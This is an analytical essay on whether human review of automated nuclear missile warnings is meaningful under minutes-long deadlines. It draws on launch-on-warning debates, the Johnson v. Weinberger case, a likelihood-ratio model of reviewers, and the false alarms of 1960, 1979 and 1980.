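# Human decisions under automated time pressure: whether they are meaningful, and how much time deliberation needs

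## The question and the systems it arises in

Some automated systems report a danger and give a person only minutes or seconds to approve or refuse a grave response. The hardest case is nuclear retaliation. The United States and Russia both watch for missile launches with satellites and radars, and keep missiles ready to fire within minutes of a warning. Military crews have to judge whether a warning is real, and a president has to decide how to respond, before the incoming warheads would land. People disagree about whether a decision made that fast is a meaningful human decision, and about how much time a person would need to make one that is.

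*Prove It Before You Use It* (Falcone, Rodriguez Cefalu and colleagues, 2023) describes such a moment from the crew's side, in a fictional scene set in 2028 and built from open sources. A technical sergeant at Buckley Space Force Base in Colorado sees a warning of an incoming missile, which he has been trained to evaluate and report in "less than two minutes". He has been through false alarms before and usually checks a warning against his sensor's settings and raw data. This time he can't, because a modernization has put machine-learning software between him and the sensors, and he no longer has access to the raw data. His report goes up the chain, and a president then has a few minutes to decide whether to fire back, without knowing if the attack is real.

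The story's two minutes are short but plausible. The timeline in *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* by Blair (2019), a former missile launch officer, allows warning crews about three minutes between the first satellite detection and their report, and the president about seven minutes to deliberate. *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War*, from the Union of Concerned Scientists, gives the crews three or four minutes and the president at most 12. The missing raw data is the speculative part of the story. Agahi (2026) writes in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* that American warning systems are semi-automated and still rely on human operators to interpret incoming data, but that the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit has announced plans for technology that would merge satellite, radar and other intelligence and find connections analysts might miss.

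### The parts of a time-limited decision

Systems of this kind share five parts: a sensor, a computer that assesses the sensor's data, a human reviewer, an action and a deadline.

In missile warning, the sensors are satellites that detect the heat of a rocket's exhaust and ground radars that pick up the missile later, in mid-flight. A 2011 instruction from US Strategic Command, the headquarters in charge of American nuclear forces, shows the computer's work most clearly. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16 “Missile Warning and NUDET Detection Operations”* (Hayes, 2026) examines this instruction, which divides warning into three jobs. Detection means picking out a launch against a background that includes the aurora and solar glare. Discrimination means using features such as the missile's direction and location to work out whether the launch threatens anyone the United States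 wants to protect. Notification means sending the result to the command centers. Operators also take part in these jobs, so the computer's assessment and the human review are less separate in practice than a diagram would suggest.

There is also more than one reviewer. *Defensive Watch*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, describes the procedure in the days of the Strategic Air Command. The command director at NORAD, the joint US-Canadian command that warns of attacks on North America, made the first judgment. The director contacted sensor sites around the world and then told the other command posts whether the launch was a threat. Such a call can provide independent evidence, meaning information about the event that does not come through the computer output under review, unless the person at the other end is reading from the same software. The president then reviews the crew's assessment. If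 the crew could not tell a real attack from a fault, a president relying on their report is unlikely to do better.

The action matters because only some responses are reversible. Bomber crews can start their engines and shut them down again. The Union of Concerned Scientists points out that a ballistic missile cannot be recalled or redirected after launch and carries no self-destruct mechanism.

The deadline is the last moment at which the action would still work, and planners find it by counting backwards. A Russian land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to reach the United States. Falcone and colleagues report that planners set aside at least five of those minutes for the launch sequence, which leaves at most about 25 for detection, assessment, communication and the decision itself. Within that time, the decision window opens when a usable warning reaches the person who decides and closes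 when a decision can no longer take effect. The crew and the president share the available time, so the longer the crew spends checking, the less time the president has.

The US Army's Counter Rocket, Artillery, and Mortar system combines the same parts outside nuclear weapons. It detects and tracks incoming shells, an operator certifies the target, and a gun fires hundreds of rounds at it. The operator has far less time than in the nuclear case. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) quotes a former operator who thought that the job "starts to reach the limits of what humans can react to".

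### In the loop and on the loop

The usual terms for the human's role come from control engineering. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) gave the definitions that many later writers repeat. With a human in the loop, a weapon can select targets and deliver force only on a human command. With a human on the loop, it can do both by itself while an operator watches and may override it. With a human out of the loop, it acts without any human input. In practice, if the person does nothing, a weapon with a human in the loop does not fire, while one with a human on the loop carries on.

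An American nuclear launch has a human in the loop by these definitions, since it requires the president's order. A 2024 White House framework on AI in national security forbids agencies from using AI intended to remove the human "in the loop" from actions critical to informing or carrying out that order.

DiNapoli, an army lawyer, thinks the vocabulary is no longer useful, and two of his reasons bear directly on time pressure. The first is that whether someone is in the loop depends on which process is meant. A driver using adaptive cruise control is in the loop if the process is driving the car, and on the loop if it is keeping a distance from the car ahead. The second, more damaging reason is that the phrase sets no standard for what the person does. Someone who presses "fire" whenever a red light comes on is in the loop, and so is someone who understands the system and can shape its output.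 The fictional sergeant at Buckley is in the loop whether or not he has his raw data.

A reviewer who approves whatever the computer reports is a rubber stamp. Human Rights Watch recognized this problem in 2012 when it counted some on-the-loop weapons as fully autonomous because their human supervision was so limited. This classification seems right, but it doesn't establish how much supervision is enough.

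### False alarms, missed attacks and the clock

A warning of an attack can be true or false, and the president can launch or not launch. Falcone and colleagues single out two of the four combinations as the ones to avoid: an irreversible launch in response to a false warning, and a failure to launch when the attack is real. The corresponding errors in the warning itself are a false alarm, which reports an attack that is not happening, and a missed attack, which is real but which the system fails to report or a reviewer dismisses.

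Engineers can reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other, but they cannot eliminate both. The Strategic Command instruction describes the relationship between doing the warning job and producing mistaken reports as adjustable, but says the potential for mistaken reports "can never be eliminated". Hayes shows that the military sets the balance differently for different purposes. Commanders in a regional war face short-range missiles with very short flight times, so they have chosen what the instruction calls "assured" warning, in which reports go out as fast as possible and commanders accept that more of them will be false. Little is lost if soldiers take shelter unnecessarily. For a strategic attack on the United States, where the report may lead to a nuclear launch, the same document requires warning that is both timely and unambiguous, which is much harder to achieve than to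 specify.

Launch on warning means retaliating with nuclear missiles when sensors report an attack, before any warhead has exploded. Riding out an attack means waiting until warheads have exploded before retaliating. Borning (1987), in *Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War*, describes the first as acting on the sensors' indication of an attack and the second as acting on positive verification that an attack has taken place.

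The pressure to launch on warning comes from missiles in fixed silos, whose positions the enemy knows and which an accurate warhead can destroy. A government that wants to be sure of using those missiles has to launch them before the warheads arrive, so it must decide within the warheads' flight time. Command posts are vulnerable in the same way. Blair (2020), in *Loose cannons*, recalls that as a launch officer in the 1970s he doubted that a president would survive a Soviet first strike and get an order out. Missile submarines at sea do not create the same pressure, because an attacker cannot readily find them.

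Officials and other writers use the terms inconsistently. US officials usually say "launch under attack", which suggests that something has already exploded. According to the National Security Archive (2019), which publishes declassified records, the Joint Chiefs of Staff in the Cold War defined that phrase and "launch on warning" identically, as a launch between the detection of an attack and the arrival of the first warhead. Other writers reserve "launch under attack" for a launch on firmer evidence, either from a second kind of sensor or from actual detonations. The Canadian Network to Abolish Nuclear Weapons' *Terminology* notes that official spokespeople have sometimes denied a policy of launch on warning while admitting to launch under attack. It classifies launches only by whether the first retaliatory missile leaves before any enemy launch, while enemy missiles are in flight, or after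 the first detonation. Most writers outside the military use "launch on warning" to mean a launch while enemy missiles are in flight.

The dispute over wording is also about how certain a warning can be. The State Department has described launch under attack as relying on several independent sensors and a judgment of the attacker's apparent intent. The Union of Concerned Scientists calls this misleading because nobody can be certain that a nuclear attack is under way until a nuclear weapon explodes. Using more sensors makes a false alarm less likely, but it does not verify an attack, so the person who has to decide still faces some uncertainty.

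Launch on warning is also an option, not a standing commitment. A Reagan administration directive said the United States would not rely on it irrevocably but should leave Soviet planners unsure. Even a president who would never use the option faces its deadline, because keeping it open means getting an answer before the warheads land.

### Three things "meaningfully human" can mean

Meaningful human control is the name for the demand that people, not machines, determine the use of force or other grave acts. Peter Asaro, a co-founder of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control whom DiNapoli cites, asks for a trained and well-informed human who is accountable for the decision and has enough time to deliberate. Calling a decision meaningfully human may mean that the person could have changed the outcome, that their choice depended on whether the warning was true, or that they can fairly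 be held responsible.

Suppose a console displays a computer's report of an attack and has two buttons, one to approve a launch and one to refuse it. If nobody refuses by the deadline, the missiles launch. Three officers each take a turn at the console.

Adams has a working console, but her commander has told her, falsely, that the session is a drill with invented data. She presses a button at random to get it over with. She has the power to stop the launch, but her choice does not depend on whether missiles are coming, and it would be unfair to blame her for what follows.

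Baker telephones a radar site, learns correctly that nothing is in flight, and presses "refuse". A wiring fault has disconnected that button, so the missiles launch anyway. He would have approved if the radar had shown an attack, so his choice depended on the truth. But his choice had no effect on the launch, and the launch is not his fault.

Cole has the same broken console and does not know it is broken. He wants a war, and he presses "approve" without looking at the screen. He could not have prevented the launch, and he would have approved any report, but most people would hold him responsible. Someone who thinks responsibility requires a real alternative might still blame him for pressing the button, though not for the launch.

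Adams is a randomizer, the term used in the debate over warning times for a reviewer whose approvals and refusals are unrelated to whether the computer is right. Cole is a rubber stamp. Baker judged well but had no power, because the button did not work. In a substantive review, the result depends on whether the computer is right, and the reviewer is able and permitted to refuse.

Fair responsibility is also different from the blame that institutions assign, and having a person at the console guarantees little beyond somebody to blame. The researcher Madeleine Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for the tendency to blame the person operating a system for faults elsewhere in it. DiNapoli's example is the destroyer USS *John S. McCain*, which collided with a tanker near Singapore in 2017, killing ten sailors. The Navy blamed the crew and charged the captain with homicide, but the National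 Transportation Safety Board later found that the design of the ship's touch-screen steering system had made the crew's errors more likely.

Extra minutes mostly affect whether a choice can depend on the truth. They would not have reconnected Baker's button or changed what Cole wanted. They would help the sergeant at Buckley only if he could use them to check something, such as his old raw data or a second sensor.

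There are four main views on nuclear warning. Critics hold that a person given minutes cannot judge the computer's output and only adds chance to its decision. Clifford Johnson made a related complaint about the lack of time in *Johnson vs. Weinberger*, which the United States Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit heard in 1985. Others hold that trained people can judge a warning in minutes, and Borning thought they had done so in the American false alerts of 1979 and 1980. A third view is that people make the real decision beforehand, when they write the plan. The physicist Richard Garwin proposed a wholly predetermined procedure that left the leadership only to confirm that a massive attack was under way. The fourth view is that governments should change the timetable. It has a precedent in a Carter administration critique, published by the National Security Archive, which granted that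 a president could decide in a few minutes but added that "he shouldn't, as a matter of policy, have to do so".

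## The view that a human given minutes only adds chance

By the late 1960s, critics argued that a president who approved a launch on warning would be deciding very little. Herbert York, a former director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, complained in 1969 that only a "preprogrammed President" would have a say, and he thought it morally unacceptable to make so terrible a decision at such short notice. Schaefer (1981), in *‘Launch On Warning’*, quotes York and goes further, calling the president's veto "nearly useless" because there would be no time for a technically informed decision, let alone a politically informed one.

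A sharper version of this complaint, the randomizer claim, is that putting a person after the computer is like putting a coin toss there. Its strongest form has four premises: the reviewer sees only the computer's output, cannot check it in the time available, has never experienced a real attack, and must answer anyway. If all four are true, the answer depends on things like temperament, training, or how the last false alarm went, which have no connection with whether an attack is under way.

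Nobody can read a warning satellite's raw signal. Borning explains that a computer must process the data before the reviewer sees it, which takes up to a few minutes. The reviewer may also have other information. The American procedures that Hayes examines call for "dual phenomenology", which means comparing two kinds of sensor that respond to different physical effects, such as an infrared satellite and a radar. A radar track counts as independent evidence as long as the same fault has not corrupted both. But two messages can carry the same evidence, because the network sends each sensor report over both a fast communications path and a slower, hardier one. Software at the receiving center deletes the second copy so that nobody processes it as a new event, but nothing similar removes the duplicate when a president hears one warning from two officers. The premise is therefore most plausible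 in the first minutes, when only the satellites have detected anything, and it gets weaker once the missiles should be visible to radar.

Whether a reviewer can check the warning depends largely on what has gone wrong. A telephone call may be enough to find a faulty part, but a cause that nobody has thought of is much harder to find. In October 1960 the warning radar at Thule, in Greenland, reported a missile attack after its signals bounced off the rising moon, and officers needed 15 to 20 minutes to establish that the warning was false. Thompson uses the episode in *There Will Always Be Another Moonrise* to argue that designers can never list in advance everything that might look like an attack. The Thule equipment could have worked to specification and still been wrong, because the specification left out the moon. The critics' case is strongest for omissions of this kind, because the reviewer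 has to work out the cause from scratch before the deadline.

Thompson's article also supports the premise about experience. Nobody can test a launch-on-warning system in live use, and a simulated test only repeats the assumptions that went into the design. He is writing about computers, but people who train on simulators have the same problem. A warning crew gets practice on false alarms, sometimes a lot of it, but never sees a real attack to compare them with. A crew that has correctly dismissed fifty warnings therefore has little idea whether it would recognize a true one.

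The last premise is that the reviewer must answer anyway. Doing nothing is an answer, since the warheads will land regardless. But people who have to answer a question they can't judge don't usually answer at random. They may go along with the computer, follow the procedure, or refuse on principle. The science writer Nigel Calder, whom Schaefer also quotes, thought that a president shown overwhelming electronic evidence might still refuse to act until warheads began exploding. So even if all four premises are true, they show only that the answer is unconnected to the truth. It could still be nearly always yes, nearly always no, or a mixture.

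### Johnson v. Weinberger

Clifford Johnson, a computer manager at Stanford University, asked a court to declare "launch-on-warning capability" in peacetime unconstitutional. He filed his complaint against Caspar Weinberger, President Reagan's defense secretary, on February 29, 1984, without a lawyer but with the backing of the group Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility. Johnson was a Londoner and said he acted because of the deployment of American cruise missiles in his hometown.

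Johnson later posted the main part of the complaint to the RISKS Digest, an online forum about the dangers of computers, where it appeared in *RISKS-1.2* (1985). He defined the capability as any set of procedures under which the United States might retaliate with nuclear missiles it could not recall, in response to an electronically generated warning and before anyone had conclusively confirmed that hostilities had begun. This definition covers a launch that a president has thought about for ten minutes as well as one that a machine triggers by itself.

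He then argued that the response time was too short for "competent judgment" by the president or his agents. The capability was therefore "essentially autonomous", he said, which created a substantial probability of accidental nuclear war through computer-related error. That probability in turn meant surrendering two powers that the Constitution assigns to people, Congress's power to declare war and the president's power to command the armed forces. In a second count, he alleged a breach of the United Nations Charter, which obliges members to settle peacetime disputes without endangering peace.

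The weak step in the argument is from "no competent judgment" to "essentially autonomous." Lack of time might well make a president judge badly, but a system is autonomous only if the president makes no difference to what it does. Calder's frightened president, who refuses because he cannot bear to say yes, makes a very large difference. Johnson's wording fits a rubber stamp better than a randomizer, and he did not use the word "randomizer" in the complaint.

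A district court dismissed the suit in July 1984. Johnson appealed, and three judges of the United States Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit heard the case on July 10, 1985. His attorney, Claudia Brisson, argued that a launch on a mistaken warning would start a nuclear war before Congress could declare one. She also argued that it would take away the president's ability to exercise discretion, and so delegate his power as commander in chief to a computer. When a judge asked whether Congress could cure the problem by approving the system, Brisson replied that this would answer the argument about Congress but not the one about the president. Only the argument about the president depends on time, because a president who can exercise real discretion in the minutes available has not delegated his power.

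One of the judges put the theory more starkly than Brisson had. As he described it, the decision to strike would pass to a computer with no human involved, and installing the system would itself be a decision to fight a nuclear war if certain events occurred. He stated the delegation argument clearly but left out the president's veto, and the dispute is about whether that veto has any value.

John Penrose, who appeared for the government, said the issue was whether courts should deal with launch on warning at all, when the Constitution leaves military and diplomatic affairs to Congress and the president. He said it did not matter whether the policy was "the dumbest idea since the Dred Scott decision", the Supreme Court's 1857 ruling that Black Americans could not be citizens. His one practical argument was that a submarine off the coast might land a missile on Washington in three minutes,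 and he doubted that the Constitution forbade the government to build something that could make an attacker expect retaliation. Johnson had argued that such short warning was a reason to prohibit the capability.

A judge also remarked that every machine is fallible, including cars. But engineers fix cars and billing programs by watching them fail and correcting the fault. Thompson objects to launch on warning because nobody would be left to correct the fault after a mistaken launch.

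The judges kept returning to whether the capability existed. Brisson first said that officials openly threatened it and that it was certainly possible, then that it did exist, and then that the complaint might need amending to say so. That uncertainty mattered when the court upheld the dismissal in November 1985. According to *The State* (1985), a roundup of short news items in the Los Angeles Times, the court ruled that there was no evidence that the government had officially adopted a launch-on-warning policy, and that federal courts cannot give advisory opinions. The district court had dismissed the suit for a different reason, that it raised political issues which courts are not competent to decide. The Reagan administration was deliberately vague about its plans, which can't have helped Johnson prove his case.

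The ruling did not settle the question of competent judgment. The Ninth Circuit considered launch on warning again in a 1988 opinion by Judge Beezer. A later court has cited that opinion on standing, the rule that plaintiffs must show an injury of their own.

Johnson stated his objection more carefully in a 1990 post to the RISKS Digest. Other contributors had been discussing a list of critical tasks that people should not entrust to computers, and the list included early warning. Johnson disagreed, writing that early warning is clearly beneficial because it gives people time to take cover or prepare. The trouble starts only when an immediate, "use-or-lose" decision to retaliate depends on it. This argument is better than the one in the complaint because it identifies the problem as the link between the warning and an irreversible act. If a false alarm only leads bomber crews to start their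 engines, a reviewer who is no better than a coin toss does little harm.

His example of a dangerous link was the Rapid Execution and Combat Targeting system, a half-billion-dollar upgrade then in development. It would let crews launch land-based missiles within a couple of minutes and would automate the checking of launch codes in the silos. Johnson pointed out that standing orders already required crews to carry out a launch as soon as the codes arrived. The crews are not meant to question a valid order, so all the judgment in the system has to come from the people who assess the warning and from the president.

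### The effect of a review on the odds

The claim that a reviewer only adds chance can be stated exactly. Take all the alarms that reach a reviewer. Let h1 be the probability that the reviewer approves an alarm when the attack is real, and h0 the probability that the reviewer approves one when it is false. Real alarms get through at the rate h1 and false ones at the rate h0, so among the approved alarms the proportion of real to false is the old proportion multiplied by h1/h0:

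odds that an approved alarm is real = odds before the review × h1/h0

The fraction h1/h0 is the likelihood ratio of the review. When it is 1, the approval adds no information. This is the case for a rubber stamp, where h1 and h0 are both 1, and for a randomizer, where they are equal but below 1.

Suppose 1,000 alarms arrive and one in a hundred is real. Ten are then real and 990 are false, so the starting odds that an alarm is real are 1 to 99.

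| Reviewer | h1 | h0 | Real alarms approved | False alarms approved | Odds that an approved alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubber stamp | 1 | 1 | 10 | 990 | 1 to 99 |
| Coin-flipper | 0.5 | 0.5 | 5 | 495 | 1 to 99 |
| Good reviewer | 0.9 | 0.1 | 9 | 99 | 1 to 11 |
| Two good reviewers who err independently | 0.81 | 0.01 | about 8 | about 10 | 9 to 11 |

The coin-flipper halves both mistaken and warranted launches, so the ratio between them stays the same. The good reviewer gets nine cases in ten right, but eleven of every twelve launches this person approves are still mistakes, because false alarms so heavily outnumber real ones at the start. The same reviewer has also prevented 891 mistaken launches while blocking one warranted launch. People will therefore think the review poor if they want to know whether they can trust an approval, but excellent if they want to know whether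 having a reviewer was worthwhile.

For an approved alarm to be as likely true as false, a single reviewer would need a likelihood ratio of 99. Since h1 cannot be more than 1, h0 could not be more than 1/99, so the reviewer would have to catch about 99 percent of false alarms without refusing any real ones. For an approved alarm to be 99 times as likely to be true as false, the reviewer could let through only about one in 9,800 false alarms.

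A second reviewer helps a great deal if the two err independently, because their likelihood ratios then multiply. In the example, 9 times 9 is 81, which brings the odds close to even. But a second reviewer who reads the same screen and is misled by the same fault adds little or nothing. A long chain of command therefore gives less protection than its size suggests, because the protection depends on how many separate observations of the sky its members have between them.

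The starting odds of 1 to 99 are an illustration, and nobody knows the true figure. In a memorandum published by the National Security Archive, William Odom of President Carter's national security staff wrote that warning systems were "just not good enough" to establish that American missiles were under attack, which was in effect a complaint about the starting odds. The odds also change with events. In a grave crisis they might be 1 to 1 before anyone reviews the alarm, and the good reviewer would then raise them to 9 to 1. But the reviewer may change as well. A writer in *The Nation*, whom Schaefer cites, feared that in a period of extreme tension jittery generals and a jittery president would look at a mistaken signal with less skepticism. In that case h0 would rise just when the consequences of a false approval are worst.

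Political context can also help the reviewer. Thompson argues that one cannot tell what caused a sensor reading without knowing the circumstances. A president who refuses because the other side has no reason to attack that day has not checked the computer's work, but the refusal is still better than chance if false alarms are more likely than real attacks to come on quiet days. The randomizer claim therefore requires that the reviewer know nothing useful that the computer has not already taken into account, which is a stronger premise than that the reviewer cannot check the computer's work.

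### What a random veto is worth

Even a reviewer who flips a coin has some use. In the example, the coin stops half the mistaken launches and half the warranted ones. That prevents 495 mistaken launches, any one of which might have begun a nuclear war, but also blocks five of the ten warranted ones. Whether that is a good exchange depends on how bad each kind of error is.

Refusing an alarm avoids a mistaken launch 99 times in 100 and blocks a warranted one the other time. On average, refusal does less harm than approval unless blocking a warranted launch is more than 99 times as bad as making a mistaken one. Many people would say it is less bad, since missile submarines would survive to retaliate later. But if refusing half the alarms by coin flip is better than refusing none, refusing all of them is better still. If blocking a warranted launch is more than 99 times as bad, the best policy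 is to approve every alarm. The coin's average harm is always between the harms of these two policies, so one of them is always at least as good as the coin. Someone convinced that the reviewer only adds chance should therefore want either to end launching on warning or to remove the reviewer.

The main thing this leaves out is deterrence. An attacker who expects an even chance of hitting empty silos may be nearly as reluctant to attack as one who is sure they will be empty. If so, a random veto keeps most of the benefit of launch on warning while avoiding half of the mistaken launches. Richard Garwin, who favored launch on warning as a deterrent, accepted that no safeguards could remove all chance of error and thought the risk worth taking. But an attacker responds to what he believes about the reviewer. A president who secretly intended to refuse every alarm would deter just as well as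 one who tossed a coin, and would never launch by mistake.

### Randomizer or rubber stamp

Critics of short deadlines often move between two complaints. One is that the person will simply do what the machine indicates. William Perry, a former head of research at the Pentagon, seems to have had this in mind when he said that launch on warning "amounts to turning over the decision to start World War III". The other is that the person will react unpredictably. The complaints are easy to treat as one because in both cases the approval carries no information, but they can't both be true of the same person facing the same alarm, and they predict different behavior. Given a mixture of real and false alarms, someone who follows the machine approves practically all of them, while someone who reacts at random refuses a noticeable share, which is the same for real alarms as for false ones.

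On a graph with h0 on the horizontal axis and h1 on the vertical, both running from 0 to 1, every reviewer who adds no information lies on the diagonal from bottom left to top right. The rubber stamp is at the top right, a president who refuses everything is at the bottom left, and reviewers who decide at random lie between them. A reviewer with real skill is above the diagonal. Time pressure could push a skilled reviewer toward the diagonal by removing the chance to check anything. It could also make the reviewer readier to approve or to refuse, with much of the skill intact. Knowing that people make more mistakes under a deadline is not enough to tell which of these has happened.

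Every missile-attack alarm that crews have faced so far has been false, so their responses are evidence about h0 but not about h1. Each dismissal of a false alarm counts against the strict rubber-stamp view. A run of dismissals also counts against the coin-flipper, since a coin would give ten in a row only about once in a thousand tries. But a reviewer who dismissed nine alarms in ten without looking at them would produce the same run about a third of the time, and one who dismissed every alarm would always produce it. Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater, who investigated the false alerts of 1979 and 1980, concluded that the country had to rely on the "collective judgment" of the crews to recognize false alarms, but no one has seen whether crews would also recognize a real attack.

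Evidence about h1 has to come from exercises and laboratory experiments, where organizers can mix real cases with false ones and count how many of each the reviewers approve. This evidence has the same weakness that Thompson found in simulated tests, since reviewers see only the kinds of failure that somebody thought to include.

The two diagnoses also call for different remedies. A rubber stamp may have good information available and not use it, so requiring the reviewer to reach a judgment before seeing the computer's might help. That would not help a randomizer, who has no information to use. Telling a randomizer to be more skeptical would not help either, because it would only lower h1 and h0 together. A randomizer needs a second source and enough time to consult it.

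## The view that trained people can judge a warning in minutes

Crews have dealt with false warnings of missile attack for decades, and nobody has ever launched a missile because of one. Defenders of human review give the crews much of the credit. Hart and Goldwater (1980) took this view in their official report, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, after two false alerts that June. They wrote that the electronics had produced wrong information, but "the human part correctly evaluated it" and prevented any irrevocable reaction. Defense Secretary Harold Brown wrote in a secret memo to President Carter, which Time later quoted, that he expected the automated parts of the system to mislead people occasionally but saw "no chance" that anyone would do something irretrievable as a result.

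The argument depends on people having information that the computer lacks, such as what the other sensors show, what a real launch looks like, how the equipment has been behaving lately, and whether anyone has a reason to attack today. They don't also have to be better than the computer at processing signals. A reviewer who uses this information well is more likely to approve a true alarm than a false one, so the review's likelihood ratio is above 1. The reviewer already has most of this information when the alarm goes off, so a few minutes might be enough.

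### How experts decide quickly

In the 1980s the psychologist Gary Klein and two colleagues studied the commanders of firefighting companies, who have to act before they can systematically compare options. They found that commanders usually thought of only one option, though they had expected them to weigh up to two. A commander recognized the kind of fire he was facing, and a plausible response came to mind. He then imagined carrying it out. If it seemed likely to work, he gave the order. If it had a flaw, he tried to fix it, and he moved on to another response only if he couldn't. Klein called this recognition-primed decision making. It is fast because the commander has already spent more than ten years learning from real and imagined fires.

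As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Daniel Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell who would do well, but results from the training school showed that his assessments were almost worthless. In 2009, in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, Kahneman and Klein agreed on two conditions for trusting a fast expert judgment. The situation must offer cues that reliably go with one outcome and not another, and the expert must have learned those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback. Firefighting meets both conditions reasonably well, but picking stocks does not. An expert's confidence cannot replace these conditions, because a skilled hunch and an unskilled one feel the same to the person who has them.

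Some parts of missile warning meet the conditions better than others. Deciding whether a detection is a rocket, and where it is heading, comes fairly close. Burning rocket motors have a characteristic infrared signature, and crews practice on real launches because other countries often test missiles. In 1979 alone, American crews held more than 1,600 conferences to evaluate detections and changes to their sensors. Crews learn whether they were right within about half an hour, when something lands or nothing does.

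Deciding whether the equipment has gone wrong is a different skill, and it was hard for the crews to learn in 1980. NORAD spokesmen told Hart and Goldwater that a computer or communications device sent false information perhaps two or three times a year. Nobody had kept records of these errors before June 1980. An officer might see one or two during a posting and never learn the cause.

Critics point out that nobody has practiced recognizing a real attack. Kahneman and Klein use the term "fractionated expertise" for professionals who are skilled at some parts of their job and not at others, and they warn that the boundary is hard to see, both for the professionals and for people watching them. Peacetime feedback makes it harder to see, because dismissing the alarm has always turned out to be right, so a crew that dismisses alarms for bad reasons gets the same encouragement as one that does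 so for good reasons.

Kahneman and Klein do give the defenders some support, because they count the ability to notice that a case fits no familiar pattern as a sign of genuine expertise. An officer who has watched hundreds of launches can notice that a display looks wrong without having seen a nuclear attack.

### Two kinds of sensor

American crews can also rely less on hunches because of dual phenomenology, the rule that has them check infrared satellites against ground radars.

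The second sensor supplies independent evidence because the things that cause false alarms in one kind of sensor rarely cause them in the other. Sunlight on high clouds can look like rocket exhaust to an infrared satellite, but it produces no radar echo. The rising moon returned radar signals to Thule in 1960, but it does not look like hundreds of motors igniting over Siberia. Suppose each kind of sensor falsely reported a mass attack in one hour out of every 10,000, or a little less than once a year. If the causes were unrelated, both would do so in the same hour about once in 11,000 years. Those rates are invented, and real sensors share software, communications lines and maintenance crews, so their errors are not completely independent, but even partial independence makes simultaneous false alarms much less likely.

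Waiting for radar to detect a missile leaves less time to decide. Borning notes that the radars in Alaska, Greenland and Britain detect a missile from Russia only about 15 minutes into its flight, when half the flight is over. A coastal radar can detect a submarine's missile within minutes of launch, but that missile has a shorter distance to travel.

The rule has two gaps. It protects against a faulty sensor, but not against a fault in the computers and cables between the sensors and the screen, as in the alarms of 1979 and 1980. It also confirms only that there is a rocket, which may not be part of a nuclear attack, as in the alarm of 1995.

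### The exercise data of November 1979

On November 9, 1979, American warning screens showed about 1,400 Soviet missiles headed for North America. According to *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (Wright 2015), earlier false warnings had looked odd, but this one had every sign of an all-out attack on command centers, bombers and land-based missiles. It was not confined to NORAD's screens, so it did not seem to be a local fault.

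The attack was a simulation, created by exercise data that someone had let into the live NORAD computer. The display did not help expose it, because the exercise's designers had meant it to look real. Checking the sensors directly could expose it, because no satellite or radar had detected anything. Dual phenomenology would not have protected a reviewer who saw only NORAD's processed picture, because simulated data can show satellites and radars in perfect agreement.

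Officers called a Threat Assessment Conference, which brings in people as senior as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The commander of NORAD decides whether there is a threat. In the meantime, ten fighter aircraft took off from bases in the northern United States and Canada. Borning says the alert lasted six minutes, but the National Security Archive, in the headline to its collection of the records, says NORAD concluded after eight minutes that an "attack was underway". The two accounts are hard to reconcile. If the headline is right, the people at NORAD at first believed the computer, and this case is a much weaker example of quick human correction than it is usually presented as.

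Finding the cause took far longer than ending the alert. NORAD (1980) set up a review board modeled on an aircraft accident investigation, and the board spent four months on tests and analysis. This partly answers the critics' argument about unforeseen causes, because a reviewer doesn't have to find out why the computer is wrong as long as he can check evidence that hasn't passed through it. The officers at Thule had a harder problem because the radar itself was picking up the moon.

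Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, describes a similar Soviet case. On January 13, 1978, a radar commander in the Far East was showing his system to a visiting party official and ran the combat computer in training mode without telling his superiors. The training data showed a missile attack from China, and the alarm went to every command center up to the General Staff. The early-warning army's command center canceled the alarm about seven minutes before the first simulated missile was due to land.

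### The failed chip of June 1980

The best-documented case began at the Strategic Air Command (SAC) in Nebraska, which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles. SAC was one of four posts that evaluated warnings, along with NORAD, the Pentagon's command center and a backup in Maryland. The reconstruction in the Russian Nuclear Forces Project's *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) draws on declassified documents that disagree about some details, but the sequence on June 3 was roughly this:

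| Time (Eastern) | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:25 a.m. | SAC's screen shows 2 submarine-launched missiles, then 200 |
| 2:27 | SAC orders bomber and tanker crews to start their engines |
| 2:28 | NORAD reports that no sensor has detected anything |
| 2:29 | SAC's screen clears and the crews shut down their engines |
| 2:31 | SAC's screen shows 2,020 land-based missiles |
| 2:37 | The Pentagon's screen shows 200 submarine-launched missiles |
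| 2:39 | The Pentagon duty officer calls a conference of the command posts |
| 2:40 | NORAD assesses the information as false |
| 2:49 | The duty officer raises the call to a Threat Assessment Conference |
| 2:51 | The Pacific Command's airborne command post takes off |
| 2:54 | NORAD gives a formal "no" |
| 2:57–2:58 | The conference and SAC's alert end |

Air Force personnel told Hart and Goldwater's investigators that every command post had decided within minutes that the data were wrong, because no sensor showed any missiles, the numbers followed no pattern that an attack would produce, and different posts were seeing different attacks. Only the sensor check was independent of the computer's output. The other two reasons came from that output, which happened to be incoherent, and they would not have been available in November 1979.

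The fault was in a chip that cost less than 50 cents. NORAD tested its lines to the other posts by sending them a constant stream of messages in the format of a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The chip turned some of the zeros into twos at random. NORAD's own screens were normal, and it had no display of what it was sending out. SAC and the Pentagon could catch the error because they also received data directly from satellites and coastal radars, and the false missiles appeared only on the circuit from NORAD.

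The crews judged the alarm correctly, but they were slow to end it. NORAD reported the sensors clear within three minutes, which is about how long the alert lasted in Borning's account. The whole incident lasted 33 minutes, longer than a missile takes to fly from Russia. Hart and Goldwater say that the duty officer called the Threat Assessment Conference to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. The Russian Nuclear Forces Project finds this explanation too generous, since nobody needed a higher-level conference to dismiss data that everyone already thought was false. The conference set off a new round of precautions, including the takeoff in the Pacific. The operators had checklists, but none covered what to do if they didn't trust the machine.

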